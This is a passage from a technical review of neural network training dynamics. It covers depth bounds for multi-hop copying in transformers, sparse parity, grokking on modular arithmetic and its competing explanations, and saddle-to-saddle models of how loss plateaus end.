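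Their example is the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a. The last token is a. The previous a is at position 6 and is followed by b, so the one-hop answer is b. The second hop starts from that b, at position 7. The most recent b before it is at position 4 and is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c. There is no earlier c, so a third hop would return a blank.

It would be natural to expect each hop to need its own layer. In fact, one head per layer, vectors of fixed length and

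$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers are enough, because a network can join hops together. After two layers, every position can know where its first hop leads. In the third layer, each position looks at that destination and reads where the next hop leads from there, so it now knows the result of two hops. The next layer joins two of these double hops into four. Each further layer doubles the length of the chain, even though the task looks sequential, because all positions work on their own chains at the same time.

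Sanford and colleagues also argue that a much shallower network can't do the task, but their argument depends on an unproved conjecture. They compare a transformer to a large group of computers, each with too little memory for the whole input, that alternate between calculating and exchanging messages. Such a group can imitate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's number of layers. The conjecture, which computer scientists widely believe, is that the group needs about $\log N$ rounds to tell one ring of $N$ connected points from two separate rings of half the size. If this is true, a transformer needs depth of order $\log k$ for $k$ hops. The result applies to long chains and to networks whose total width, the number of heads times the length of the vectors, grows more slowly than $k$. It gives only the rate of growth, so it doesn't show that the exact number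 of layers in the formula is necessary.

Training experiments produced the same pattern. Sanford and colleagues trained networks with two to six layers and between 500,000 and 5 million weights, on sequences of 100 tokens with four different symbols. Every network had to solve chains of all lengths from 0 to 16:

| Layers | Chains the trained network solved well | Longest chain the formula allows |
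|---|---|---|
| 4 | up to 4 hops | 7 hops |
| 5 | up to 8 hops | 15 hops |
| 6 | up to 16 hops (the longest tested) | 31 hops |

The middle column follows the doubling argument exactly. Sanford and colleagues say that the limit of the trained networks matches the formula itself, but their summary of the results supports the doubling more clearly than the exact formula. The improvement probably comes from depth rather than from the extra weights in deeper networks, because the pattern remained when they made the networks wider. They also found attention patterns that closely matched the intermediate steps of the hand-built solution, which suggests that the networks had learned a similar method. The results describe networks at the end of training, so they don't show whether the networks learned each chain length suddenly.

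A model can also gain extra steps through chain of thought, in which it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer then needs at least $k$ such tokens for $k$ hops, unless its size grows in proportion to $N/k^6$, where $N$ is the length of the input. A number of tokens proportional to $k is enough. Written tokens can therefore replace layers, but an extra token doesn't double the number of hops as an extra layer does. For 16 hops, a deep network needs six layers, while a small one-layer network has to write at least 16 tokens on very long inputs. The inputs must be very long because $16^6$ is almost 17 million, and the theorem gives no useful bound when $N$ is much smaller than that.

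### More heads in one layer

Width can replace depth, but the network has to be very wide. If its vectors are as long as the whole input, one attention layer can gather the entire text into a single vector, and an MLP can do the rest. Sanford and colleagues point out that depth then brings no advantage, at least if the MLP can compute any function. For an input of a million tokens, each position would need a vector of a million numbers.

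Adding heads is another way to widen a layer. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved that a single layer with $k$ heads and no MLP can determine whether the number of ones among $k$ bits is odd or even, but not when there are $k+1$ bits. Their result assumes no limit on the length of the layer's vectors or the precision of its numbers.

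The case of one head and two bits shows why. The network answers "odd" if a certain score is negative. This score is a fraction with a positive denominator, so only the sign of the numerator $s$ matters. Each term in the numerator depends on at most one of the two bits, which means that

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

A correct network would need both terms on the left to be zero or positive and both terms on the right to be negative, which is impossible. With $k$ heads, putting the fractions over a common denominator produces products of $k$ factors, each depending on at most one bit. Every product therefore leaves out at least one of the $k+1$ bits, and a similar cancellation follows.

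The same argument shows that $k$ heads in one layer can't solve the $(k+1)$-hop task, whatever the width or precision. For example, a single head can't follow two hops. Ordinary copying is one hop, so for copying this result rules out only a network with no heads. The older theorem with Alice and Bob applies to copying itself, so it is still the relevant one for induction heads, even though a network with enough width or precision can meet its bound.

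In this model, very long vectors can't make up for missing heads. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no answer, a network with $k$ heads never needs vectors longer than $2k+1$. A single layer with $2^n$ heads can compute every yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, but that means about a million heads for 20 bits. Almost all such functions need on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. Copying may well be one of the functions that need fewer, so this result doesn't show that copying needs exponentially many. It remains an open problem to name a specific function that a few layers can compute with a modest number of heads but that a single layer can compute only with exponentially many.

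Rajaraman and colleagues cite a proof by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga that no fixed one-layer transformer can tell odd from even on inputs of every length, even with an MLP after the attention layer. Their own exact count of heads applies only to transformers without an MLP.

### Other kinds of attention

Standard attention compares every position with every other, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Many alternatives need less computation, but some lose the advantage of depth. Sanford and colleagues studied low-rank attention, which replaces the full table of comparisons with a compressed version. On long enough inputs, it needs either at least $k$ layers for $k$ hops or a width that cancels most of the reduction in computation. Similar results hold for attention restricted to a sliding window with a few global positions, and for recurrent networks,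 including the newer Mamba design, which read a text in order and carry forward a summary of limited size.

Attention can still copy with few layers without comparing every query with every key. In *Fast attention mechanisms*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied attention in which each query looks only at keys similar to it, which the network finds by hashing similar vectors into the same buckets. They proved that this kind of attention can solve ordinary copying with a fixed number of layers, and $k$ hops with a number of layers of order $\log k$. Their construction uses vectors whose length grows with the input, though more slowly than the input itself, whereas standard attention can use vectors of fixed length.

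Their experimental result is weaker than the theorem. Hashing doesn't provide a usable gradient, so they trained a two-layer network with a form of standard attention and then converted it to use hashing. On one-hop copying with 100 tokens and four symbols, the converted network's error rate fell to 10% at best, with more than 32 hash tables. That is far better than guessing, which would be wrong about 75% of the time, but well short of reliable copying. Because hashing was added only after training, the experiment also doesn't show how a network with hashing would learn.

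### Depth and the timing of the transition

A lower bound describes which functions a network can represent. It can explain why a network that is too shallow and too narrow never learns to copy, but not when a deeper one learns to, or why it does so suddenly. Sudden learning is not limited to tasks, such as copying, that need a second layer. Gopalani and Hu's moving-sum network had one layer and one head, and its loss still showed a long plateau followed by a sharp drop. One-layer networks can also grok modular arithmetic.

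A network with enough layers to represent the right solution also may not learn it. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a result by Ye, Fu, Jia and Sharan on deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected. A simplified transformer with $L$ layers can represent a method that works for points up to $3^L$ links apart. Depending on the training data, gradient descent learns either this method or a shortcut based on how many links each point has. More layers can also slow training, since they lengthen the plateau in some mathematical models.

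Going from one layer to two makes a large difference to copying in language models, but adding more layers after that makes very little. Olsson and colleagues' full-scale models had between 4 and 40 layers, and all of them went through the transition in roughly the same window of training, as far as their sparse checkpoints show. The deeper models were also wider, so a speed-up from width could in principle have hidden a delay from depth. Aoyama and colleagues also found no effect of model size, and one formula for predicting when the transition happens doesn't include size.

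## Experiments on parity and modular arithmetic

Researchers understand the sudden gains on parity and modular arithmetic better than any others that don't depend on a second attention layer. In both cases, they have found quantities inside the network that change steadily while accuracy on new examples stays low.

### Finding the relevant bits

In a sparse parity task, the input is a string of $n$ random bits, of which only $k$ matter. The network must say whether the number of ones among those $k$ bits is odd or even, and it must learn from examples which bits matter. If the second, fifth and ninth bits of a ten-bit string are the relevant ones, the answer for 0100100010 is "odd", because all three are ones. Flipping any one of these three bits changes the answer, but flipping the other bits has no effect.

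The task is hard because a network that uses only some of the relevant bits does no better than guessing. If the answer depends on the second, fifth and ninth bits, a network that uses only the second and fifth is right exactly half the time. The loss stays flat as well, so a more forgiving metric doesn't reveal gradual progress.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of small network on this task, including some with a single neuron, using new examples at every step. With inputs of up to 30 bits, of which up to four were relevant, every main type of network succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs, given a suitable learning rate. In most runs, the error stayed level for a long time and then fell steeply.

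The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the network. If $\alpha$ were 1, doubling the length of the string would multiply the training time by 4 for two relevant bits and by 16 for four. This growth rate is close to a known lower limit for gradient descent on this problem when the labels are slightly noisy. The difficulty is computational rather than a lack of data. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, and each example rules out about half of the remaining choices, so about 15 examples usually contain enough information to identify the right three.

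### Slow growth instead of random search

The plateau might occur because training changes the weights more or less at random until it happens to find the right bits. Accuracy would then stay at chance and jump when it found them. The training times alone don't rule this out, because trying sets of $k$ bits one after another would also take about $n^k$ attempts.

Other evidence counts against random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first attempt as on any later one, so some runs should finish very early. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none did. Runs with the same starting weights also finished at similar times even when they saw different examples, so training time depends mostly on the starting weights. A wider network should also search faster, because more neurons would be searching at once, but beyond a certain width the training time stopped falling.

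What happens instead is that the weights on the relevant bits slowly pull ahead. To see why, write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity is the product of the relevant bits. Take a single neuron whose weights all start at 1, and which outputs the sum of its inputs if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With a simple loss that rewards agreement between output and answer, the average gradient for the weight on bit $i$ is

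$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,x_i \prod_{j \in S} x_j \cdot \mathbf{1}\big(\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0\big)\Big]$$

where $S$ is the set of relevant bits and the last factor is 1 if the sum is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. If bit $i$ is relevant, it appears twice in the product and cancels out, which leaves $k-1$ bits. If it is irrelevant, the product has $k+1$ bits. The sign of the sum is more strongly correlated with the shorter product. With five bits, two of them relevant, the gradient is −3/16 for each relevant weight and +1/16 for each of the others. A training step therefore raises the relevant weights three times as much as it lowers the rest.

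Barak and colleagues call this difference in size a Fourier gap. It exists from the first step, before accuracy has improved. In longer strings the gap is very small, and random variation between examples hides it in any one step. Over many steps the variation largely averages out, while the gap's small effects on the relevant weights add up.

This explains the slow progress but not the steep fall at the end. To explain the fall, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums together, each containing one relevant bit. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. For three relevant bits with weights that start at 1, the weight at time $t$ is $1/(1-t)$, in suitable units. It reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The irrelevant weights don't grow, but there are so many of them that together they outweigh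 the relevant ones until late in the run. Barak and colleagues proved that for three or more relevant bits and long strings, such a network spends almost all of its training with an error of at least 49%.

For ordinary networks, they tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It rose gradually while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and behaved differently when the network trained on pure noise. They call such a quantity a progress measure, and *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) credits their paper with introducing the idea.

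The proof for ordinary two-layer networks needs batches of about $n^k$ examples, so large that the right bits stand out after a single step, but the networks in the experiments succeeded even with one example per step. The plateau also depends on the network. In wide two-layer networks that raise each neuron's input to the $k$-th power, the error fell at a steady rate from the beginning.

### Generalising long after fitting

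A network trained repeatedly on the same small set of parity examples may grok, meaning that it succeeds on new examples only long after it has fitted the old ones. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this delay in networks trained on arithmetic tables (*Grokking*, 2022).

The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using half of all possible equations. Each number was represented as an unrelated symbol, with no information about its size or order. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. There was little sign of generalisation until step 100,000, and accuracy on the other half of the equations took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

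These figures are better evidence of a delay than of a sudden jump. If the rise began around step 100,000 and ended near a million, it took up to nine times as long as the plateau before it. The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a different table, when the network trained on about 25–30% of the equations, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins to test the separate question of whether grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense.

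### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network has learned once it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. Every step used the whole training set, so an epoch (one pass through the data) was a single step.

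The network turns addition into rotation. Imagine a clock face with 113 marks. To add 100 and 20, one moves 100 marks round and then 20 more, which passes the top once and ends at 7. The network does this with several clocks at once, on which one unit corresponds to different angles $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It represents $a$ and $b$ by the sine and cosine of their angles, $\phi_a = w_k a$ and $\phi_b = w_k b$, and then uses the identity

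$$\cos(\phi_a + \phi_b) = \cos\phi_a \cos\phi_b - \sin\phi_a \sin\phi_b$$

together with the matching one for the sine. From these it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every possible answer $c$ and adds the results over the different $k$. The cosine is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise. A single clock would barely separate the candidates, because its best wrong answer scores 0.998. The wrong answers that score well differ from clock to clock, so adding several clocks widens the lead of the right one.

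The main network used five such frequencies. The evidence for this mechanism is unusually good. Weighted sums of the five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything else from the logits, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful. When they removed from the MLP's output the ten directions that carry these sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

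### What changes during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure how far the rotation method had developed at earlier points in the run. The restricted loss is the loss when only these frequencies remain in the logits, so it is low if the rotation method works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when these frequencies are removed. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and remain after the removal, so the excluded loss is high only if the network relies on the rotation method.

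| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat and low | starts to fall | rises | flat and high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network gradually switches from memorised answers to rotation on its training examples, with no visible effect on training or test loss. Performance on new examples improves in the cleanup stage, probably because the memorised part gives confident wrong answers for unfamiliar pairs, which outweigh the rotation method's output until weight decay has shrunk the memorised part.

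In Nanda and colleagues' training run, the circuit formed gradually, but the test loss and the total size of the weights dropped suddenly. A measure of how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies rose sharply at the same stage. Their conclusion that grokking is a gradual process "rather than being a sudden shift" is therefore right about the circuit's formation but too strong for the whole run.

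The results also show that sudden gains do not require a deep network. Nanda and colleagues' network had one layer, and some of Barak and colleagues' parity networks had one neuron. According to *Beyond Progress Measures*, some researchers suspected that grokking was peculiar to transformers until others found it in different kinds of network. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking even in linear regression, which has no hidden layers.

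### The objection to progress measures

Researchers usually build a progress measure after they know the solution. Barez and colleagues describe researchers analysing the finished mechanism and then applying the measure to earlier checkpoints. Calculating the restricted loss requires the list of key frequencies the network ends up using, which can vary between runs. Someone watching a new run at epoch 5,000 therefore couldn't have calculated it.

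Knowing the end point also makes it too easy to find a quantity that changes smoothly. For example, the distance between the current weights and the final ones shrinks during most of almost any run, whatever the network is learning. The restricted and excluded losses are more informative because each tests what the network at a given checkpoint can do with or without a specific part. But both are ablations of saved checkpoints, so they can't show what would have happened if something had kept the key frequencies from growing.

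The objection applies less to the weight-movement measure for parity, which can be computed during training without knowing the relevant bits. However, this measure shows only that some weight is growing, and the reason to expect that growth came from a mathematical analysis of that one task. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks on a single task and that they cannot predict when the transition will come. More general signals exist, but in one test in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026), such a signal raised an alarm in 80% of the runs that grokked and in half of those that didn't.

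### Why generalisation comes late

Progress measures describe what happens before a network groks, but they don't explain why it memorises first or why it keeps changing after it reaches perfect training accuracy. At least four explanations have some experimental support.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The paper treats weight decay as a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If the generalising circuit can produce the same logits with weights half as large, it incurs a quarter of the penalty, so training slowly shifts strength towards it. Generalisation is delayed because this circuit takes longer to learn. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, but the weights needed for a general rule don't grow with the number of examples. Below some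 critical amount of data, memorising should therefore incur the smaller penalty.

Varma and colleagues derived from this a prediction that nobody had tested. They trained networks on all the data until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset of it. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The networks saw no new data in the second stage, so new data can't have overwritten what they had learned. The threshold was also the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts.

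Varma and colleagues also report semi-grokking, in which a network ends up with middling test accuracy, 83% in one example. At least six of 200 runs clearly showed it. This is weaker support for the theory, which allowed for semi-grokking without strictly predicting it. A bigger problem for the theory is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay, but weaker.

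Another explanation is based on weight norm, the overall size of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) plotted loss against weight norm and found that training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. At large norms, the network can fit its training examples but generalises badly. If it starts there, it fits them quickly but generalises well only after weight decay has brought the norm down to the bottom of the U. Liu and colleagues used this picture to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. So the norm at the start of training matters, but it doesn't have to fall for grokking to occur, since later experiments produced grokking while the norm rose.

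One of these was by Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, who used no weight decay. They propose that the network first learns with fixed features and only later changes them. In the early, "lazy" stage it behaves approximately like

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

where $w_0$ stands for the starting weights. This is a linear model in the weights, and its features, the gradients at $w_0$, stay the same throughout. If they suit the task badly, the network can fit the training examples but not the underlying rule. In one of their tasks the answer is the square of a weighted sum of $D$ inputs. With fixed features, a network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to generalise, but if it can change its features, it needs only on the order of $D$. For $D = 100$ that is roughly 10,000 against 100, and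 grokking should occur in between.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features hardly change. Raising the constant lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, including in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This may also explain why the weight norm seemed so important, since large starting weights can make a network lazy too. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a result of poor initialisation. Weight decay still has a role in this account. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards a better one, and the transition tends to be later and less sharp without weight decay.

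It remained unclear why networks often need weight decay to grok. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other regularisation. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this to rounding errors. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. At the usual 32-bit precision, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit is about 16 above all the others, their contributions to the sum can therefore be lost to rounding. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the gradient for the right answer disappears.

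Prieto and colleagues found that generalisation stopped when these errors began, and that both happened later at 64-bit precision. They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, so that a logit of 16 becomes 17 instead of almost nine million. Networks that had stayed at chance then grokked without weight decay, even though their weight norm increased.

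The logits grow so large because, after the network reaches perfect training accuracy, scaling them all up still lowers the loss without changing any of the network's answers. When Prieto and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that scales up the logits, the networks generalised without the usual delay. But rounding errors in the softmax can't cause every case of grokking, because Kumar and colleagues also observed it with a squared-error loss, which has no softmax.

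| Explanation | Intervention that supports it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient circuits | Cutting the data after grokking reverses it | Grokking without weight decay |
| Weight norm | Changing the initial norm creates or removes the delay | Grokking while the norm rises |
| Fixed, then changing features | Rescaling the output creates or removes the delay | Doesn't say why weight decay is often needed |
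| Limits of softmax | A replacement for softmax allows grokking without weight decay | Grokking with squared error |

These explanations overlap, and several could be right for different set-ups. Features that stay fixed at first and change late in training probably account for more cases of the delay than any other explanation, while softmax errors explain why some networks never get past memorising. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

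The delay also depends on how easy the training examples are to memorise. Prieto and colleagues normally gave each number its own input, which makes memorising easy. When they instead used a random string of 14 bits for each number, training and test accuracy on modular addition rose together. Conversely, Miller and colleagues induced grokking by adding irrelevant inputs. Whether grokking occurs on modular addition can therefore depend on how the numbers are encoded.

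### Grokking in large language models

Grokking is much harder to look for in the pretraining of a large model. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for it using ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an openly released language model. It compares 10,000 samples of the training text with 10,000 test questions in each of four areas, including mathematics and code. It focuses on samples that the model gets consistently right before pretraining ends, and examines when that happens.

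Such a comparison can show that good performance on test questions comes later than a good fit to related training text, but ten checkpoints are too few to show whether the improvement was sudden. The delay also differs in meaning from the one in modular addition, where the training and test examples come from the same table and a network that has learned the rule can answer both. A test question in mathematics may require skills that the matching training text doesn't, so the delay may only reflect the extra time needed to learn them.

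Varma and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect less abrupt changes in large models. Modular addition has two kinds of solution and nothing in between, so test performance changes sharply when one replaces the other. Language models use many circuits that differ in how efficient they are and how fast they develop. Some may still replace memorised answers abruptly, but the others would make average performance change more smoothly.

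## Mathematical models of how a plateau ends

In parity and modular addition, a quantity inside the network grows for a long time before the accuracy changes. Multiplication is enough to explain why steady growth can end in a sudden jump, even though gradient descent makes only small corrections. If a network's output depends on the product of several small numbers, each number grows slowly until the others are large, and then they all grow quickly.

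### A product of weights

Suppose that a network outputs the product $p$ of $r$ weights, and that the right output is 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-p)^2$, and every weight starts at 0.01. The calculation is simplest for gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its slope. For any one weight this rate is the remaining error, $1-p$, times the product of the other weights. Weights that start equal stay equal, so each weight $w$ follows

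$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (1-w^r)\,w^{r-1}$$

With one weight, this is $dw/dt = 1-w$. The weight moves fastest at the beginning, when the error is largest, so there is no plateau. The solution is $w = 1-0.99e^{-t}$, which reaches one half at $t = \ln 1.98$, or about 0.7.

With two weights, $p = w^2$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2w\,\frac{dw}{dt} = 2p(1-p)$$

This is logistic growth, which also describes a population that multiplies until it runs out of room. By time $t$, the ratio $p/(1-p)$ has grown by a factor of $e^{2t}$. It starts at $1/9{,}999$ and reaches 1 when $p = 1/2$, so the half-way time is $\tfrac12\ln 9{,}999$, or about 4.6.

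With three weights, the equation is $dw/dt = (1-w^3)w^2$. While $w$ is small, the first factor is almost 1, which leaves

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx w^2, \qquad w(t) \approx \frac{1}{100-t}$$

It takes 50 time units for $w$ to grow from 0.01 to 0.02, 25 for the next doubling, and 12.5 for the one after that. The exact half-way time is the integral of $1/(w^2(1-w^3))$ from 0.01 to 0.794 (the cube root of one half), which is about 99. Barak and colleagues' idealised parity network with three relevant bits follows the same equation.

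| Weights in the product | Half-way time from 0.01 | Half-way time from 0.001 | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 99 | 999 | 2.0 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 500,000 | 1.8 |

Adding weights to the product makes the plateau much longer, but the rise itself takes about two time units in every case, as the last column shows. On a graph of the whole run, the curve for three weights looks far more abrupt than the curve for one, mainly because the longer plateau leaves the rise a smaller share of the time axis.

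The table also suggests that varying the starting scale can help distinguish between explanations that predict similar loss curves. Starting ten times closer to zero adds only 2.3 units when two weights multiply each other, but 900 units when three do.

### Saddle points

If all the weights in a product of two or more are exactly zero, every slope is zero too, because each slope contains at least one other weight as a factor. Training that starts there never moves. This point is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. For two weights $a$ and $b$ near zero, the loss is approximately $\tfrac12 - ab$, so it falls if both weights move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Training that starts near the saddle point moves slowly at first because the gradient is very small, and the time it takes to get away is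 called the escape time.

When three weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are near zero, the loss is approximately $\tfrac12 - abc$. The loss is flat to second order at this saddle, so training takes much longer to escape than it does with two weights, where the loss curves downwards at the saddle.

The study of this behaviour in neural networks goes back largely to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which analysed linear networks. These networks have layers of weights but no nonlinear operations between them, so they can represent only what a single matrix could, however many layers they have. Their training is still nonlinear because the matrices multiply each other.

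For a network with one hidden layer, Saxe and colleagues divided the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, called modes. The strength $s$ of a mode is a singular value of the correlation matrix, and it measures how strongly one pattern in the input predicts one pattern in the output. Two numbers describe how much of a mode the network has learned: $a$ for the weights into the hidden layer and $b$ for the weights out of it. If the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode develops independently:

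$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab)$$

The constant $\tau$ only sets the unit of time. These are the equations for a product of two weights, with a target of $s$ instead of 1. If $a$ and $b$ start equal and their product starts at $u_0$, the network has learned half of the mode at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right)$$

With $\tau = 1$ and $u_0 = 0.0001$, modes of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 reach half their final values at times of about 2.5, 4.6 and 8.5. The network therefore learns the strongest pattern first, and the loss falls in steps. Nothing in the data or the training settings changes at any of these steps.

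In these networks, every point where the gradient is zero is either a saddle or a best possible solution, so a plateau only delays learning unless the starting weights are very unlucky. Saxe and colleagues also compared their formula with simulations that started from small random weights, which break the assumption that the modes develop separately. They used 32 inputs, each paired with 1,000 features that formed a branching hierarchy. The formula approximated a linear network reasonably well, and even a nonlinear one, though they warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

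### From simpler to more complex solutions

A network that leaves one saddle may approach another and pause again, a pattern known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain why several kinds of networks seem to follow this pattern, and why each plateau tends to correspond to a more complex solution than the one before.

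Zhang and colleagues treat a layer as a sum of similar units, which can be neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters applied across an image). Take a network with one unit, trained until it can't improve further, and add a second unit with the same incoming weights. If the two units split the original outgoing weight between them, say 30% and 70%, the larger network computes the same function. Zhang and colleagues show that its gradient is still zero, so the small network's best solution is a stationary point of the larger one. Since the larger network can usually do better, this point is typically a saddle. Repeating the step gives a series of saddles, from solutions that need one unit to solutions that need many.

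This shows where a network could pause, but training might still bypass all of these points, so the second part of the argument concerns the paths between them. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical, and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. The set of all such weight settings is an invariant manifold, a surface that training can't leave once it is exactly on it. A network that starts from a one-unit saddle and moves along the surface for two effective units will approach a two-unit solution, which is the next saddle if it isn't good enough.

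Real starting weights are random, so no two units are ever exactly identical. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why training can nevertheless stay close to these surfaces. The first applies when a unit's output is linear in its incoming weights. Near the starting saddle, the weights grow exponentially along every mode, at a rate equal to the mode's strength, so the strongest mode soon dominates in all units. If the weights start at scale $\varepsilon$ and the two strongest modes have strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, then by the time growth along the first reaches order 1, growth along the others is only of order

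$$\varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}$$

If the second mode is half as strong as the first, this is about 0.1 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.01 for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Smaller starting weights therefore separate the stages more cleanly. If two modes are equally strong, the network learns them together, and the plateau between them disappears.

The second reason applies when a unit's output is quadratic in its incoming weights, as in a simplified form of attention. Differences between units then matter more than differences between patterns in the data. Each unit involves a product of three small weights, so a small difference in starting weights grows into a large one. Under the equation $dw/dt = w^2$, a weight that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 after 49 time units, while a weight that starts at 0.01 is still below 0.02 at that time. One unit can therefore do nearly all the early learning while the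 other units' weights hardly change.

In simulations of six kinds of small network, including ones with convolutional kernels and linear attention, training paused at a solution that needed only one unit and then moved on to one that needed two. "Simple" here means that a solution can be expressed with few effective units, which may differ from what a person would call simple.

The results on where saddles and invariant surfaces exist are proven, including for ordinary attention heads. The account of how training moves between them is partly heuristic, and Zhang and colleagues work it out in detail only for two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units. They also note that the same architectures can learn smoothly from other starting weights. Copying in language models depends on heads in two different attention layers. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is therefore a plausible explanation for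 copying, but nobody has derived it from the full model.

For deep networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, theorists know most about the first escape. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved that on the best route away from zero, the strongest direction in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as strong as any other. That is a factor of 2 in the sixteenth layer, so the deeper layers start with something close to a one-unit solution. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot suggest, but haven't proved, that such networks continue from saddle to saddle.

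### How many layers start small

Deeper networks have much longer plateaus, as in the product example, only if all the layers start small. If one of two weights starts at 1 and the other at 0.01, the small one immediately grows at a rate of about 1, and the product is halfway to its target after about 0.6 time units. Saxe and colleagues had already found that very deep linear networks can learn with a delay that doesn't grow with depth, for example if the starting weights are suitable random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of the vectors that pass through them.

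Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, turned this into a law for nonlinear networks. They consider a network whose first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ while the rest start at ordinary size. Its first escape time grows like

$$\tau \sim \begin{cases} 1/\Gamma & r = 1\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon)/\Gamma & r = 2\\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)}/\Gamma & r \ge 3\end{cases}$$

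where $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the inputs correlate with the target. These are the growth rates of the product example. With one small layer, the escape time doesn't depend on the starting scale at all. With two, it depends on the logarithm, and with three or more on a power. A network with 20 layers, of which two start small, belongs in the second row. The total number of layers affects only the constant in front, as do the width and the choice of activation function.

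To derive the law, Rawal and DeWeese needed to show that the small layers grow together, as the equal weights in the example do. In a linear network this follows from an exact rule: the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers never changes. With a nonlinear activation $\sigma$, the difference drifts at a rate that depends on

$$\varphi(z) = z\,\sigma'(z) - \sigma(z)$$

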